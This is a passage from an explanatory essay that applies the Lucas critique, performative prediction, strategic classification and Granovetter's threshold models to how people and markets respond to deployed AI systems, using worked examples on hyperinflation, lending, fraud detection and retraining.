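where $\tau^2$ is the variance of individual prices around the general level and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, the share is one half. If the government creates bursts of surprise inflation until $\sigma^2$ is nine times $\tau^2$, the share falls to a tenth, and the same surprise raises output by only a fifth as much as before.

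### How four hyperinflations ended

The most dramatic evidence for a fast response comes from central Europe after the First World War. Thomas Sargent's *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982) examined how Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany ended hyperinflation. Sargent argued against the view that inflation has its own momentum. According to one widely cited estimate of the time, cutting American inflation by one percentage point would cost $220 billion of output a year, about 9% of the economy.

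Austrian retail prices rose 110-fold between January 1921 and August 1922 and nearly doubled again in September. In October they fell by about 8%, and a year later they were only 4% above their September level. The crown's exchange rate had already stopped falling in late August, when the Council of the League of Nations took up Austria's finances. Austria didn't sign the resulting agreements until 2 October, and in the meantime the government kept printing money. The agreements committed it to stop running large deficits and to create an independent central bank, which could lend to the government only against gold or foreign assets. High inflation didn't return, even though the quantity of banknotes grew more than sixfold between late August 1922 and the end of 1924.

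Prices stopped soaring just as suddenly in Germany in November 1923, in Poland in January 1924 and in Hungary in March 1924. Sargent argues that earlier attempts to stop inflation in Hungary and Germany had failed because the governments took isolated restrictive steps without changing the underlying rules. The successful reforms were regime changes, meaning lasting changes in the rules or expectations people act on. Sargent admits that it is often hard to tell from the record whether a government has changed its rules or only acted differently for a while.

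Employment didn't adjust as smoothly as prices. The number of Austrians receiving unemployment benefit rose from 8,700 in December 1921 to 167,000 in March 1923, before falling to 76,000 that November. The rise began before the currency steadied, and Sargent could not separate the effect of the reform from the disruption left by the war. In Poland, unemployment rose from about 68,000 in December 1923 to 160,000 the following August. James (2024), in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*, concludes that stabilisation brought substantial recession and unemployment. A policy announcement that people believe can therefore move prices within weeks, while the labour market takes a year or more to adjust.

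Marshall Steinbaum, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, objects that the four inflations "were actually one big inflation". If so, they are much less than four independent tests. The dates partly answer this objection, because the inflations ended at different times, up to a year and a half apart, and each ended alongside a reform in that country. Lopez and Mitchener (2018), in *Uncertainty and Hyperinflation*, find that uncertainty about economic policy helped push these same countries into hyperinflation, which fits the idea that expectations also mattered as inflation rose. These cases show how fast people can respond to a change of rules, but they are weak evidence about ordinary policy decisions, because the countries were desperate and made very public promises under foreign supervision or after a currency had collapsed.

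### Small for how long?

Most policy decisions do not change the underlying rules, or regime. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, divide the effect of a decision into a direct effect, which assumes that people's beliefs about the regime stay fixed, and an extra effect that arises if people come to think the regime has changed. They call an intervention modest if its direct effect is well within the usual range of variation, and they use about two standard deviations as the warning level. A model estimated on past data should remain reliable for a modest intervention.

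They tested the idea in a simulated economy where the central bank follows one of two rules. Under one, the money supply grows by about 3% a year on average, and under the other by about 13%. The public sees how fast money grows but not which rule is in force, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. At the start, the public is 98% sure of the low-growth rule. The bank then tries two interventions of equal total size. The first adds a surprise of two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. The second adds eight standard deviations in each of the first four months and then stops.

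After four years, the small persistent intervention had affected output far more through beliefs than the big burst had. Under the small intervention, the public's confidence in the low-growth rule had fallen to 4%, and this loss of confidence lowered output by 3.5 standard deviations. The burst quickly convinced people that the rule had changed, but they returned to their old view when it ended, and the effect on output after four years was only 0.17 standard deviations. In the first few months, though, the burst had a large effect through beliefs, so it would matter more to anyone who could be ruined in that time.

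The result also depends on how different the possible regimes are. When Leeper and Zha based the regimes on American data, with money growing at 6.4% or 9.4% a year, both interventions had almost no effect through beliefs (0.06 and 0.05 standard deviations). They conclude that many of the Federal Reserve's routine decisions are modest. Harrison (2014) applies the same test to central banks' announcements about future interest rates.

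This counts against the claim that gradual release is safe because each step is small. People who see several small steps in the same direction can predict where they are heading. Smaller steps still help, since halving the monthly surprise cut the effect on output from 3.5 to 0.63 standard deviations.

### Why the critique is hard to find in data

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, looked at every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" that substantiated the critique. If people changed their behaviour whenever policy changed, economists should find relationships breaking down everywhere. Ericsson and Irons also tested whether the coefficients for money demand in Britain changed when the behaviour of the variables that explain it did, and they count the result as a refutation of the critique in that case.

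But a failure to find breaks is weak evidence if the tests would miss them. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) simulated economies built so that the critique was true. People looked ahead, the central bank switched rules halfway through, and everyone recognised the new rule at once. The rules came from published estimates of how American monetary policy had changed. For each combination of economy and rules, Rudebusch generated 5,000 samples, each with 120 quarters before the switch and 120 after. Rudebusch then fitted a conventional backward-looking model to each sample and ran a standard test for a break at the correct date.

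In the median case the test found a break in 6% of samples, hardly more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. Even in the most favourable case it found one in only 15.8%. Rudebusch concludes that the old model would not have misled a central bank much, because the coefficients moved little. This conclusion is less secure for economies more sensitive to interest rates, where the coefficients moved more. The economist Jesper Lindé had found significant shifts in a similar exercise in 2001, but Rudebusch objects that Lindé's simulated economy was a poor match for the real one.

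Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the standard tests of the critique are flawed. The tests assume that a policy change doesn't affect how widely outcomes scatter around a relationship, but it can alter both the scatter and the relationship. In simulations, this assumption made the tests miss real breaks in the relationship. When Lubik and Surico allowed for the change in scatter, they found evidence for the critique in both simulated data and American data from around the early 1980s. They also agree with Lindé that small samples tend to hide instability.

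Ordinary changes in monetary policy seem to have shifted behaviour by real but often small amounts, which is weak evidence for a smooth response. But such shifts are hard to detect. Rudebusch's test missed most breaks even with sixty years of data and the exact date of the change. A company watching a new AI system has perhaps a few months of data and has to guess when people began to react. It should at least check whether outcomes have become more scattered, as well as whether their average has moved.

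### Modest deployments and regime changes

Leeper and Zha's test carries over to AI fairly directly. Suppose the online shop's detector normally declines 5% of card payments, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points from month to month. If an update declines 5.4% for a month, fraudsters have no reason to think anything has changed, but they clearly do if it declines 9%. With a steady 5.8%, no single month looks unusual. But if the monthly variations are independent, an average of 5.8% over a year is about 5.5 standard errors above normal, and a fraudster who keeps records will conclude that the shop has become stricter.

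Routine replacements under the same terms of access are therefore the most likely to count as modest interventions, provided they don't all push in the same direction. Deployments that change what people can do, or what they expect to be allowed to do, look more like regime changes. Examples are publishing a model's weights so that anybody can run it, letting AI agents make payments without approval, or a government's decision to accept an AI system's judgment in place of an official's. The size of the technical change is a poor guide to which kind of change a deployment is. For example, a company can change the rules without changing the model by letting it spend customers' money for the first time.

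Leeper and Zha's test assumes that the public starts out firmly convinced of the current regime, and they warn that their measure can mislead otherwise. This condition often fails with AI, because few people have settled beliefs about what AI companies and governments will do next. Suppose developers who have abandoned their old caution are five times as likely to make a particular release as developers who haven't. After the release, somebody who was 98% sure that the caution remained will put the chance of a change at about 9%, while somebody who was only 60% sure will put it at about 77%. A release that would be modest where beliefs are settled may therefore not be modest with AI.

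The Austrian crown recovered before anyone had signed the reform. People can likewise react to an AI system before its release, so a baseline measured before release may already reflect their reaction. For example, if a shop announces a new fraud detector in May and measures baseline fraud in June, fraudsters may have already changed their methods.

A clean record can also mislead. If a developer has seen no serious misuse of a model behind strong safeguards, that record is evidence about the model with its safeguards. It would be a bad reason to remove the safeguards, because people may behave differently once they are gone.

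### Are the deeper preferences fixed?

The usual remedy is to model what drives people's behaviour, chiefly their preferences and the technology available to them, and work out from these what they would do under a new policy. Economists call these quantities deep parameters and hope they stay the same when policy changes.

Lucas was more cautious about the remedy than its reputation suggests. He noted that technological change makes some parameters drift for reasons unrelated to policy, and he expected the parameter that governs how readily sellers shift production over time to be stable only across economies "at a similar level of development". Leeper and Zha draw on economist Leonid Hurwicz's older point that a model is structural only with respect to a particular class of changes. A model that holds when interest rates change may therefore fail when powerful AI changes technology.

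Suppose a successful fraud brings in €200. The detector lets through 5% of stolen-card attempts, which cost €5 each, so an attempt earns the fraudster €5 on average. It lets through 80% of account hijackings, so an attempt brings in €160 on average, but it takes €180 of skilled work and therefore loses €20. A model of the fraudster's motives correctly predicts the use of stolen cards. Then an AI tool cuts the cost of a hijacking to €20, and each attempt earns €140 on average. The fraudster wants money as much as before but now has reason to switch to hijacking, so the prediction is wrong.

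The deeper model is still useful because the shop can use it to calculate that hijacking becomes the fraudster's better choice once it costs less than €155. The shop can then track that cost and prepare before it falls that far. The shop could not have found this threshold in last year's fraud figures. But it has to know the fraudster's costs to use the model, and new AI tools may change them faster than the shop can find out.

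Another approach is to learn from examples how behaviour varies with policy. Muller's *Can Transformers Escape the Lucas Critique?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on data from a simulated economy. Its errors were about a tenth of those of standard statistical models. Its predictions for unfamiliar policy changes had the right direction and roughly the right size, but they overshot and oscillated. The researchers had written the economy's rules and could generate as much data from it as they liked, whereas nobody can rerun the real world under different AI releases to see how people respond.

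Preferences may not stay fixed either. People who use an AI system every day may come to want different things from it, or to trust it with decisions they would once have made themselves. Some of those responding to a new system will be AI agents, whose objectives developers can change with an update.

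## Predictions that change what they predict

Forecasters face the problem Lucas described whenever they publish a forecast. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to a forecast with enough authority and their reactions would make it wrong. If the forecaster corrected for the reaction, people would react to the corrected forecast, and so on. Many AI systems also make predictions about people who can react to those predictions. If Morgenstern was right, the developer of such a system could never correctly describe in advance the conditions it will face in use.

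### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied election polls. Both showed that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the argument. Let $\hat{y}$ be the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let $R$ be the response function, which gives the outcome that follows from each forecast. A forecast comes true if

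$$\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$$

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if no forecast were published, but a published lead makes some supporters complacent. The candidate loses a quarter of a point for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 57.5% and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 58%, the candidate loses 2 points and gets 58%, as forecast.

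A correct forecast like this exists whenever $R$ is continuous and the outcome stays between 0 and 1. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve $R$ starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. Because $R$ is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several variables.

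Because votes come in whole numbers, $R$ moves in tiny steps and could skip over the diagonal. This hardly matters when each step is one vote in millions, because some forecast will still be right to within about a vote. But a large jump can make every forecast inaccurate. For example, if the outcome is 0.8 for any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.3 for any forecast above 0.5, every forecast is wrong by more than 0.2.

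Grunberg and Modigliani thought the real world normally met their conditions. They concluded that the main difficulty is making a private prediction, one that would be right if nobody heard it (quoted in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, Rochberg 1967). Later work was less encouraging. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know $R$, including how much people will believe the forecast. If the poll has only half the expected effect on voters, the correct forecast is 58.9% instead of 58%.

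A forecast may also come true only because people believed it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who copy others, like depositors in a bank run. If all depositors copy one another and trust the forecaster, a forecast of a run will be correct even if the bank was sound. So an accurate prediction is not evidence that publishing it was harmless.

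The 1954 result also doesn't provide a way to find the correct forecast. It guarantees that one exists, but a forecaster who repeatedly publishes, watches the reaction and corrects the forecast may never reach it. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called it a tempting mistake to read their theorem as the philosopher Roger Buck had, as showing that such corrections would eventually catch up with the public. This matters for AI because developers commonly deal with changing data in the same way, by repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data.

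### Stable models and best models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers do this. The paper founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey covers. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Its example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate to cover it, and thereby makes default more likely. The word "performative" comes from philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that saying "I promise" is a performative utterance because it makes the promise.

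As before, the distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ gives the data that result from deploying each model $\theta$. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss, or error, on a data point $z$. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Ordinary machine learning keeps the data fixed and looks for the model that fits them best. Here $\theta$ appears twice, so changing the model also changes the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model:

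$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A stable model need not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which can be adapted to lending. Suppose 70% of a bank's stronger applicants and 30% of its weaker ones would repay on neutral terms. The bank offers better terms to people it expects to repay, so actual repayment rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points its prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points below.

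If a bank predicts repayment rates of 70% and 30% for two groups, the actual rates will be 74% and 26%. If it keeps retraining, it will settle on a stable model that predicts 75% and 25%, which match actual repayment exactly. The model with the lowest average squared error predicts 83.3% and 16.7%, nearly 7 points off the actual rates of 76.7% and 23.3%. Its error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which widens the actual difference and makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

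A developer who selects a system for its real-world results may end up with one that scores well because it changes people's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

Stability is easier to check than optimality, since the developer only has to retrain on current data and see whether the model changes. But it is weak evidence of safety. The bank's stable model is perfectly accurate about the weaker applicants, although it raised their default rate by 5 points. The bank can't see this in its current data, which don't show what would have happened under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

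### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model. It uses three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model moves, with changes in the data measured by the earth mover's distance. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data change. The curvature $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and after $k$ rounds of retraining

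$$\|\theta_k-\theta_{\text{PS}}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\|\theta_0-\theta_{\text{PS}}\|$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model. Changing the model by 1 unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$. This in turn moves the best-fitting model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, because the lowest point of a steep bowl shifts less than that of a shallow one. When the ratio is below 1, each correction provokes a smaller correction in the next round.

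The simplest case is a model that consists of one number, $\theta$, which it predicts every time. Suppose the actual outcome averages $1+e\theta$, where $e$ is the strength of the response. With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so for positive $e$ the ratio is just $e$. Retraining replaces the prediction with the latest average:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 1+e\,\theta_t$$

The table shows what happens when the developer starts from a prediction of 0.

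| Rounds of retraining | $e=0.5$ | $e=0.9$ | $e=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 6.51 | 113.3 |
| Eventually | 2 | 10 | Grows without limit |

All three responses are straight lines, so they are as smooth as a response can be, but retraining still diverges when $e=1.5$. For retraining to work, the response must therefore be weak as well as smooth.

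A correct prediction, −2, does exist when $e=1.5$, since $1+1.5\times(-2)=-2$. But if a developer starts at −1.99, each correction widens the gap from −2 by half, so Buck's mistake about the 1954 theorem would be serious here.

The developer also gets little early warning. After one round the three cases look identical, because the developer has observed only the response to a prediction of 0. The problem is easier to see if $e$ is negative, so that predictions tend to be self-defeating. With $e=-1.5$ the predictions go 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, swinging more widely each time.

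When the response is weak, retraining also ends near the optimal model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L_z$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound shrinks to zero as the response disappears.

The theorem also depends on how the developer chooses the next model. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, retraining can flip between two extremes forever, however weak the response. Suppose a navigation app sends all its users down whichever of two equally good roads was quicker yesterday. The app's traffic always makes that road slower, if only by a second, so the app switches everyone to the other road each morning. Travel times hardly respond to the traffic, and the instability comes from the app's all-or-nothing rule.

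### People who game the model

The best-studied cause of performative effects is strategic classification, in which people change their own data to get a better decision. Suppose a bank gives weight $\theta$ to the number of credit lines an applicant has open, with a higher score meaning a higher predicted risk of default. An applicant with $x$ credit lines wants a lower score, but changing the number costs time and money. If the applicant picks a new number $x'$ to minimise

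$$\theta x' + \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}(x'-x)^2$$

the best choice is $x'=x-\varepsilon\theta$. This is the proportional gaming that Farina and Perdomo give as an example of a smooth response. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how cheap it is to game the model, and it is also the sensitivity of the distribution map.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with public credit-scoring records of 18,357 people. In the simulation, people could change three of ten features, including how many credit lines they had open and how much of their credit they used. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, but never settled when they were easy enough to change. They also tried a more cautious method that changes the model by one small step per round. It too converged when the features were hard to change, even though none of the settings met the theorem's condition for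 that method. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but can be much stricter than a particular environment requires.

AI can increase sensitivity by making gaming cheaper. Suppose the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.5 and a new AI tool cuts the cost of each change to a third of what it was. Sensitivity triples, and if $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stay the same, the ratio rises to 1.5. A retraining schedule that has worked for years may then stop working, even though the bank hasn't changed its model or methods.

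Even a gradual fall in the cost can cause trouble. In the one-number example, the stable prediction is $1/(1-e)$, which rises from 2 to 10 as $e$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, then doubles to 20 by $e = 0.95$. Retraining also takes longer to catch up, because at $e = 0.95$ each round closes only a twentieth of the remaining gap. A company that retrains at a fixed pace would therefore fall further behind as the target moved faster.

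### When the response jumps

If the response to a prediction has a jump, there may be no stable model for retraining to reach. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, which Farina and Perdomo restate, the model again predicts one number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2, and 0 if it is higher. A developer who starts with 0 observes 1, retrains to predict 1, observes 0, and retrains to predict 0. No stable model exists, and the cycle repeats forever with every prediction off by 1, the largest possible error. The optimal model predicts 1/2 and is off by 1/2 each time, so a developer who kept that model would do better than one who always retrained on the latest data.

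Decision cutoffs produce this pattern. Suppose a school uses a model to predict each pupil's chance of graduating and gives extra help to those at or below 50%. Suppose also that a certain kind of pupil graduates with help but drops out without it. The model first predicts that these pupils will drop out, so they get help and graduate. The school retrains the model on these results, and the new model predicts that pupils of this kind will graduate. The next year, such pupils get no help and drop out.

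The jump that Farina and Perdomo report from Wisconsin's public schools is in the same direction, with students just below the cutoff more likely to graduate than those just above it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that schools want this kind of performative effect, but it makes the model harder to evaluate. If the help works, a student who was correctly flagged as at risk graduates, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

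One prediction covers everybody in the alternating example, whereas a cutoff moves the total only gradually if people's scores are well spread. Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate the sensitivity for a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score is at least $\theta$. Scores run from 0 to 1. Getting a loan changes a person's chance of repaying by $\lambda$, which could mean an improvement, because the money helps, or a decline, because the debt is a burden. A change in the cutoff affects only the people whose scores lie between the old cutoff and the new one. If at most a share $B$ of applicants falls in each unit of score, then

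$$\text{TV}\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \lambda B\,|\theta-\theta'|$$

where TV is the total variation distance and $\lambda$ is the size of the effect. The sensitivity, which they call $L$, is therefore $\lambda B$.

Suppose a loan changes the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points. If scores are spread evenly, $B$ is 1 and $L$ is 0.2. But if half of all applicants have scores between 0.70 and 0.75, $B$ is at least 10 and $L$ is at least 2, even though the bank's rule and the effect of a loan are the same. This crowding is common where people know the cutoff, since an applicant who can reach a score of 0.70 has little reason to raise it further.

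### Stable models can be hard to find

In the one-number example, a developer can easily calculate the stable model without retraining, even when $e=1.5$. Deploying 0 gives an average of 1, deploying 1 gives an average of 2.5, and the line through those two points meets the diagonal at −2.

This is much harder with many parameters and a curved response. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1 by some fixed amount. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general method for finding it. Another PPAD-complete problem is finding an equilibrium in a game between several players, where each does the best they can against the others. An efficient method for finding stable models would provide an efficient method for every problem in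 PPAD.

The result holds even when the loss is bowl-shaped and well-behaved and the distribution map has no jumps. Perdomo and colleagues had already proved that a stable model exists under those conditions if the range of possible models is closed and bounded. The 1954 answer to Morgenstern also proved only existence, which is of limited use to a developer who needs the model itself. Like other hardness results, this one concerns the worst cases, and a particular application may be as easy as the straight line. Developers can also avoid the problem by deploying a random mixture of models, which can be stable whatever the response.

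### Coverage at the stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro ask whether conformal prediction can maintain its guaranteed coverage on the data that a stable model produces. They find a sharp change at $L=1$, where $L$ is the sensitivity measured in total variation distance.

If $L$ is 1 or more, no method that uses a limited amount of data can guarantee the coverage in every such environment and also give useful answers, even if "useful" only means sometimes ruling out an outcome. A method that always answers "this borrower will either repay or default" has perfect coverage but doesn't help the bank.

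The proof uses two environments that look almost the same. The actual repayment rate is always slightly higher than the bank's prediction in the first, say by 0.01 percentage points, and lower by the same amount in the second. If the bank predicts 50%, it will see 50.01% or 49.99%, and with a thousand loans it can't realistically tell which. Yet the only stable prediction is 99.99% in the first environment and 0.01% in the second. At the stable point, "will repay" is the right answer in the first environment and "will default" is right in the second, so the bank would have to choose without knowing which environment it is in.

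If $L$ is below 1, the guarantee becomes possible, but the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2}$$

The need for more data comes from the same feedback as in the one-number example. If the average outcome is $a+L\theta$, the stable prediction is $a/(1-L)$, so a small error in the estimate of $a$ becomes $1/(1-L)$ times as large at the stable point. At $L=0.9$ the error is ten times as large, and because statistical error falls with the square root of the sample size, the developer needs 100 times as much data to compensate. The developer needs 4 times as much at $L=0.5$ and about 11 times as much at $L=0.7$. One of their methods, which makes weaker assumptions about the loss, needs up to $1/(1-L)^3$ times as much, or 1,000 times at $L=0.9$.

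In their simulations, which covered values of $L$ up to 0.7, the number of observations needed to bring coverage within 2 points of its target also rose with $L$. Their fitted line implies about 200 observations when $L$ is 0, 525 when it is 0.5 and 1,290 when it is 0.7. The last two figures are 2.6 and 6.3 times the first. These ratios are smaller than the 4 and 11 in the formula because part of the number needed doesn't depend on $L$.

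In a test on credit-scoring data, simulated applicants gamed the model. Ordinary conformal intervals, calibrated on old data, fell well below their 90% coverage target as gaming got stronger. Intervals calibrated after retraining stayed close to 90%, but they were considerably wider when gaming was strong. Fresh data can therefore restore a guarantee when the response is weak enough, but the predictions become less precise.

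### How much depends on the number 1?

The impossibility result covers the worst environments with a given $L$, but many other environments with the same $L$ are harmless. $L$ is the largest ratio between any two models, including models that nobody would deploy. The card thieves who gave up at a strictness of 0.70 made $L$ infinite, but a shop that never sets strictness above 0.50 would not encounter that jump. Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge that $L$ summarises the whole response in one number, and they suggest more local measures of sensitivity as a next step.

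The two environments in the proof also take a long time to separate. If each round of retraining moves the bank's prediction by 0.01 percentage points, getting from 50% to 99.99% takes about 5,000 rounds, or nearly 14 years of daily retraining. Until then, the bank can calibrate its prediction sets on current data. The theorem is therefore more relevant to the long-term risk of repeated retraining than to next month's coverage.

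The value of $L$ also depends on how the developer measures the distance between models. In the crowded lending example, $L$ was 2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the bank uses a credit score from 300 to 850, the cutoff is measured in much smaller units and $L$ falls to about 0.004, although no applicant behaves differently. A threshold at 1 is therefore meaningful only if a unit of distance between models is properly matched to a unit of change in the data. The units are properly matched in the two-environment proof, because the model is a predicted probability and the best model equals the actual frequency. Changing units doesn't affect Perdomo and colleagues' ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, because the changes in $\beta$ and $\gamma$ exactly cancel the change in $\varepsilon$.

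Choosing how to measure the distance between two versions of a general-purpose AI system is hard. Two versions of a chatbot can have very different parameters and behave almost identically, while a small change to the parameters can remove a safeguard. Comparing behaviour seems better, for example by the share of requests that the two versions answer differently. But two versions might differ on only one request in a thousand, all of them requests for help in breaking into computer networks. If the new version changed the mix of cyberattacks by 5 percentage points, the ratio of that change to the distance between the versions would be 0.05 divided by 0.001, or 50. Weighting requests by how dangerous they are would give a smaller ratio, but the developer would have to know in advance which requests matter.

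Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating $L$ from pilot deployments before a full release. If the estimate is 1 or more, they advise giving predictions less weight in decisions, since collecting more data won't help. A bank could use its score to adjust the size of a loan by a few per cent instead of using it to decide whether to lend. The advice about reducing $L$ is sound even if the exact threshold is uncertain. But a pilot can only give a lower bound on $L$. A shop that tries strictness levels of 0.50 and 0.60 will measure a mild response and learn nothing about the cutoff at 0.70. A small pilot may also provoke less of a reaction than a full release, because few people have a reason to learn how to game a system that isn't widely used.

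Pilots have another problem if people remember earlier models. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in the basic theory, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The same model must therefore always produce the same data, which won't happen if fraudsters keep the skills they learned under an earlier detector. Researchers have extended the theory to environments with memory, but a developer would then need to know how the environment's response depends on the whole history of deployments.

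### What the evidence says about real responses

Much of the numerical evidence in this literature comes from responses that researchers designed. Both credit-scoring experiments used real financial records, but the researchers wrote the rule by which applicants gamed the model and set its strength. The experiments therefore show what happens at each level of sensitivity, but not which level real applicants would reach.

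The Wisconsin schools provide real-world evidence, but only about a jump at one cutoff in one kind of decision. For elections, Rochberg cites a 1960s review of research on pre-election polls and early broadcasts of results. The review found no evidence of a large net effect on who won, but some evidence of several small effects. In the terms of the 1954 papers, that would make $R$ nearly flat and a correct public forecast easy to find.

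However, a small net effect can hide larger effects that cancel out. If a poll persuades 3% of voters to join the likely winner and another 3% to support the underdog, the result hardly changes, although 6% of voters reacted. A later poll that reached mostly one of these groups could have a much larger effect. Rochberg also thought that controlled experiments would be least useful for the cases that matter most, because nobody can reproduce a national economy or an election in a laboratory. Testing the release of a powerful AI system is difficult for the same reason, since a pilot would have to be as large as a real release to provoke the full response.

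## How gradual pressure produces sudden collective change

In the simplest models of performative prediction, each voter or loan applicant reacts to a forecast independently. But people also react to one another. A shop may accept payments from AI agents only once enough of its competitors do, and a depositor may leave money in a bank only while others do. The total response can then jump, even if the pressure on each person grows slowly and everyone has a different threshold for reacting.

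### A hundred people in a square

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed this with a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

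If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by somebody whose threshold is 2, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends. The two distributions of thresholds are only 0.01 apart in total variation distance, yet the share of people rioting falls from 100% to 1%. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker.

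A calm outcome is therefore weak evidence that people are far from acting. Granovetter also imagines crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds. In about 51% of these crowds, at most one person riots, because either nobody has threshold 0, or only one person does and nobody has threshold 1. Likewise, if a company releases an AI system in one country and nothing happens, it can't safely assume that a very similar country will react the same way.

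### When each joiner brings in another

Let $F(r)$ be the share of people whose threshold is at most $r$, with thresholds now measured as shares of the crowd. If a share $r_t$ is rioting at one moment, the share rioting at the next is $F(r_t)$. The crowd settles when

$$r = F(r)$$

This is a fixed point, like a forecast that comes true. Starting from calm, the crowd stops at the lowest one.

An even spread of thresholds is a special case, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with a mean of 25% and varied only its standard deviation. Solving the equation gives these results.

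| Standard deviation of thresholds (points) | Share rioting | Slope of $F$ at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.21 |
| 11 | 1.7% | 0.39 |
| 12 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| 12.2 | 5.5% | 0.91 |
| 12.3 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 |

The average threshold is the same in every row. Up to a standard deviation of 12.2, a slightly wider spread of thresholds adds a few rioters. Just above that, the equilibrium with few rioters disappears and almost everybody riots. Granovetter thought the cause would look so trivial compared with its effect that nobody would identify it.

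The slope of $F$, written $s$, determines how far a small disturbance spreads. If an outside event brings in an extra 1% of the crowd, those people bring in another $s$%, who bring in $s^2$%, and so on, for a total of $1/(1-s)$%. That is 1.3% in the first row of the table, 3.6% in the third and about 11% in the fourth. When the slope reaches 1, each joiner brings in one more and the total no longer has a limit. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 had a slope of 1, which is why a single gap in the thresholds stopped others from joining.

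As with retraining, the process settles only if each reaction produces less than one further reaction. The retraining condition must hold for every possible model, whereas a crowd can absorb a small push as long as the slope of $F$ is below 1 near the crowd's current position. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, $F$ has only one fixed point, and gradual pressure can't make the crowd jump.

### Two outcomes from the same bank

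A bank can face a sudden run even when small disturbances die out. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) trace this to the service banks provide. Banks let depositors withdraw at any moment, but invest in loans that take time to pay off.

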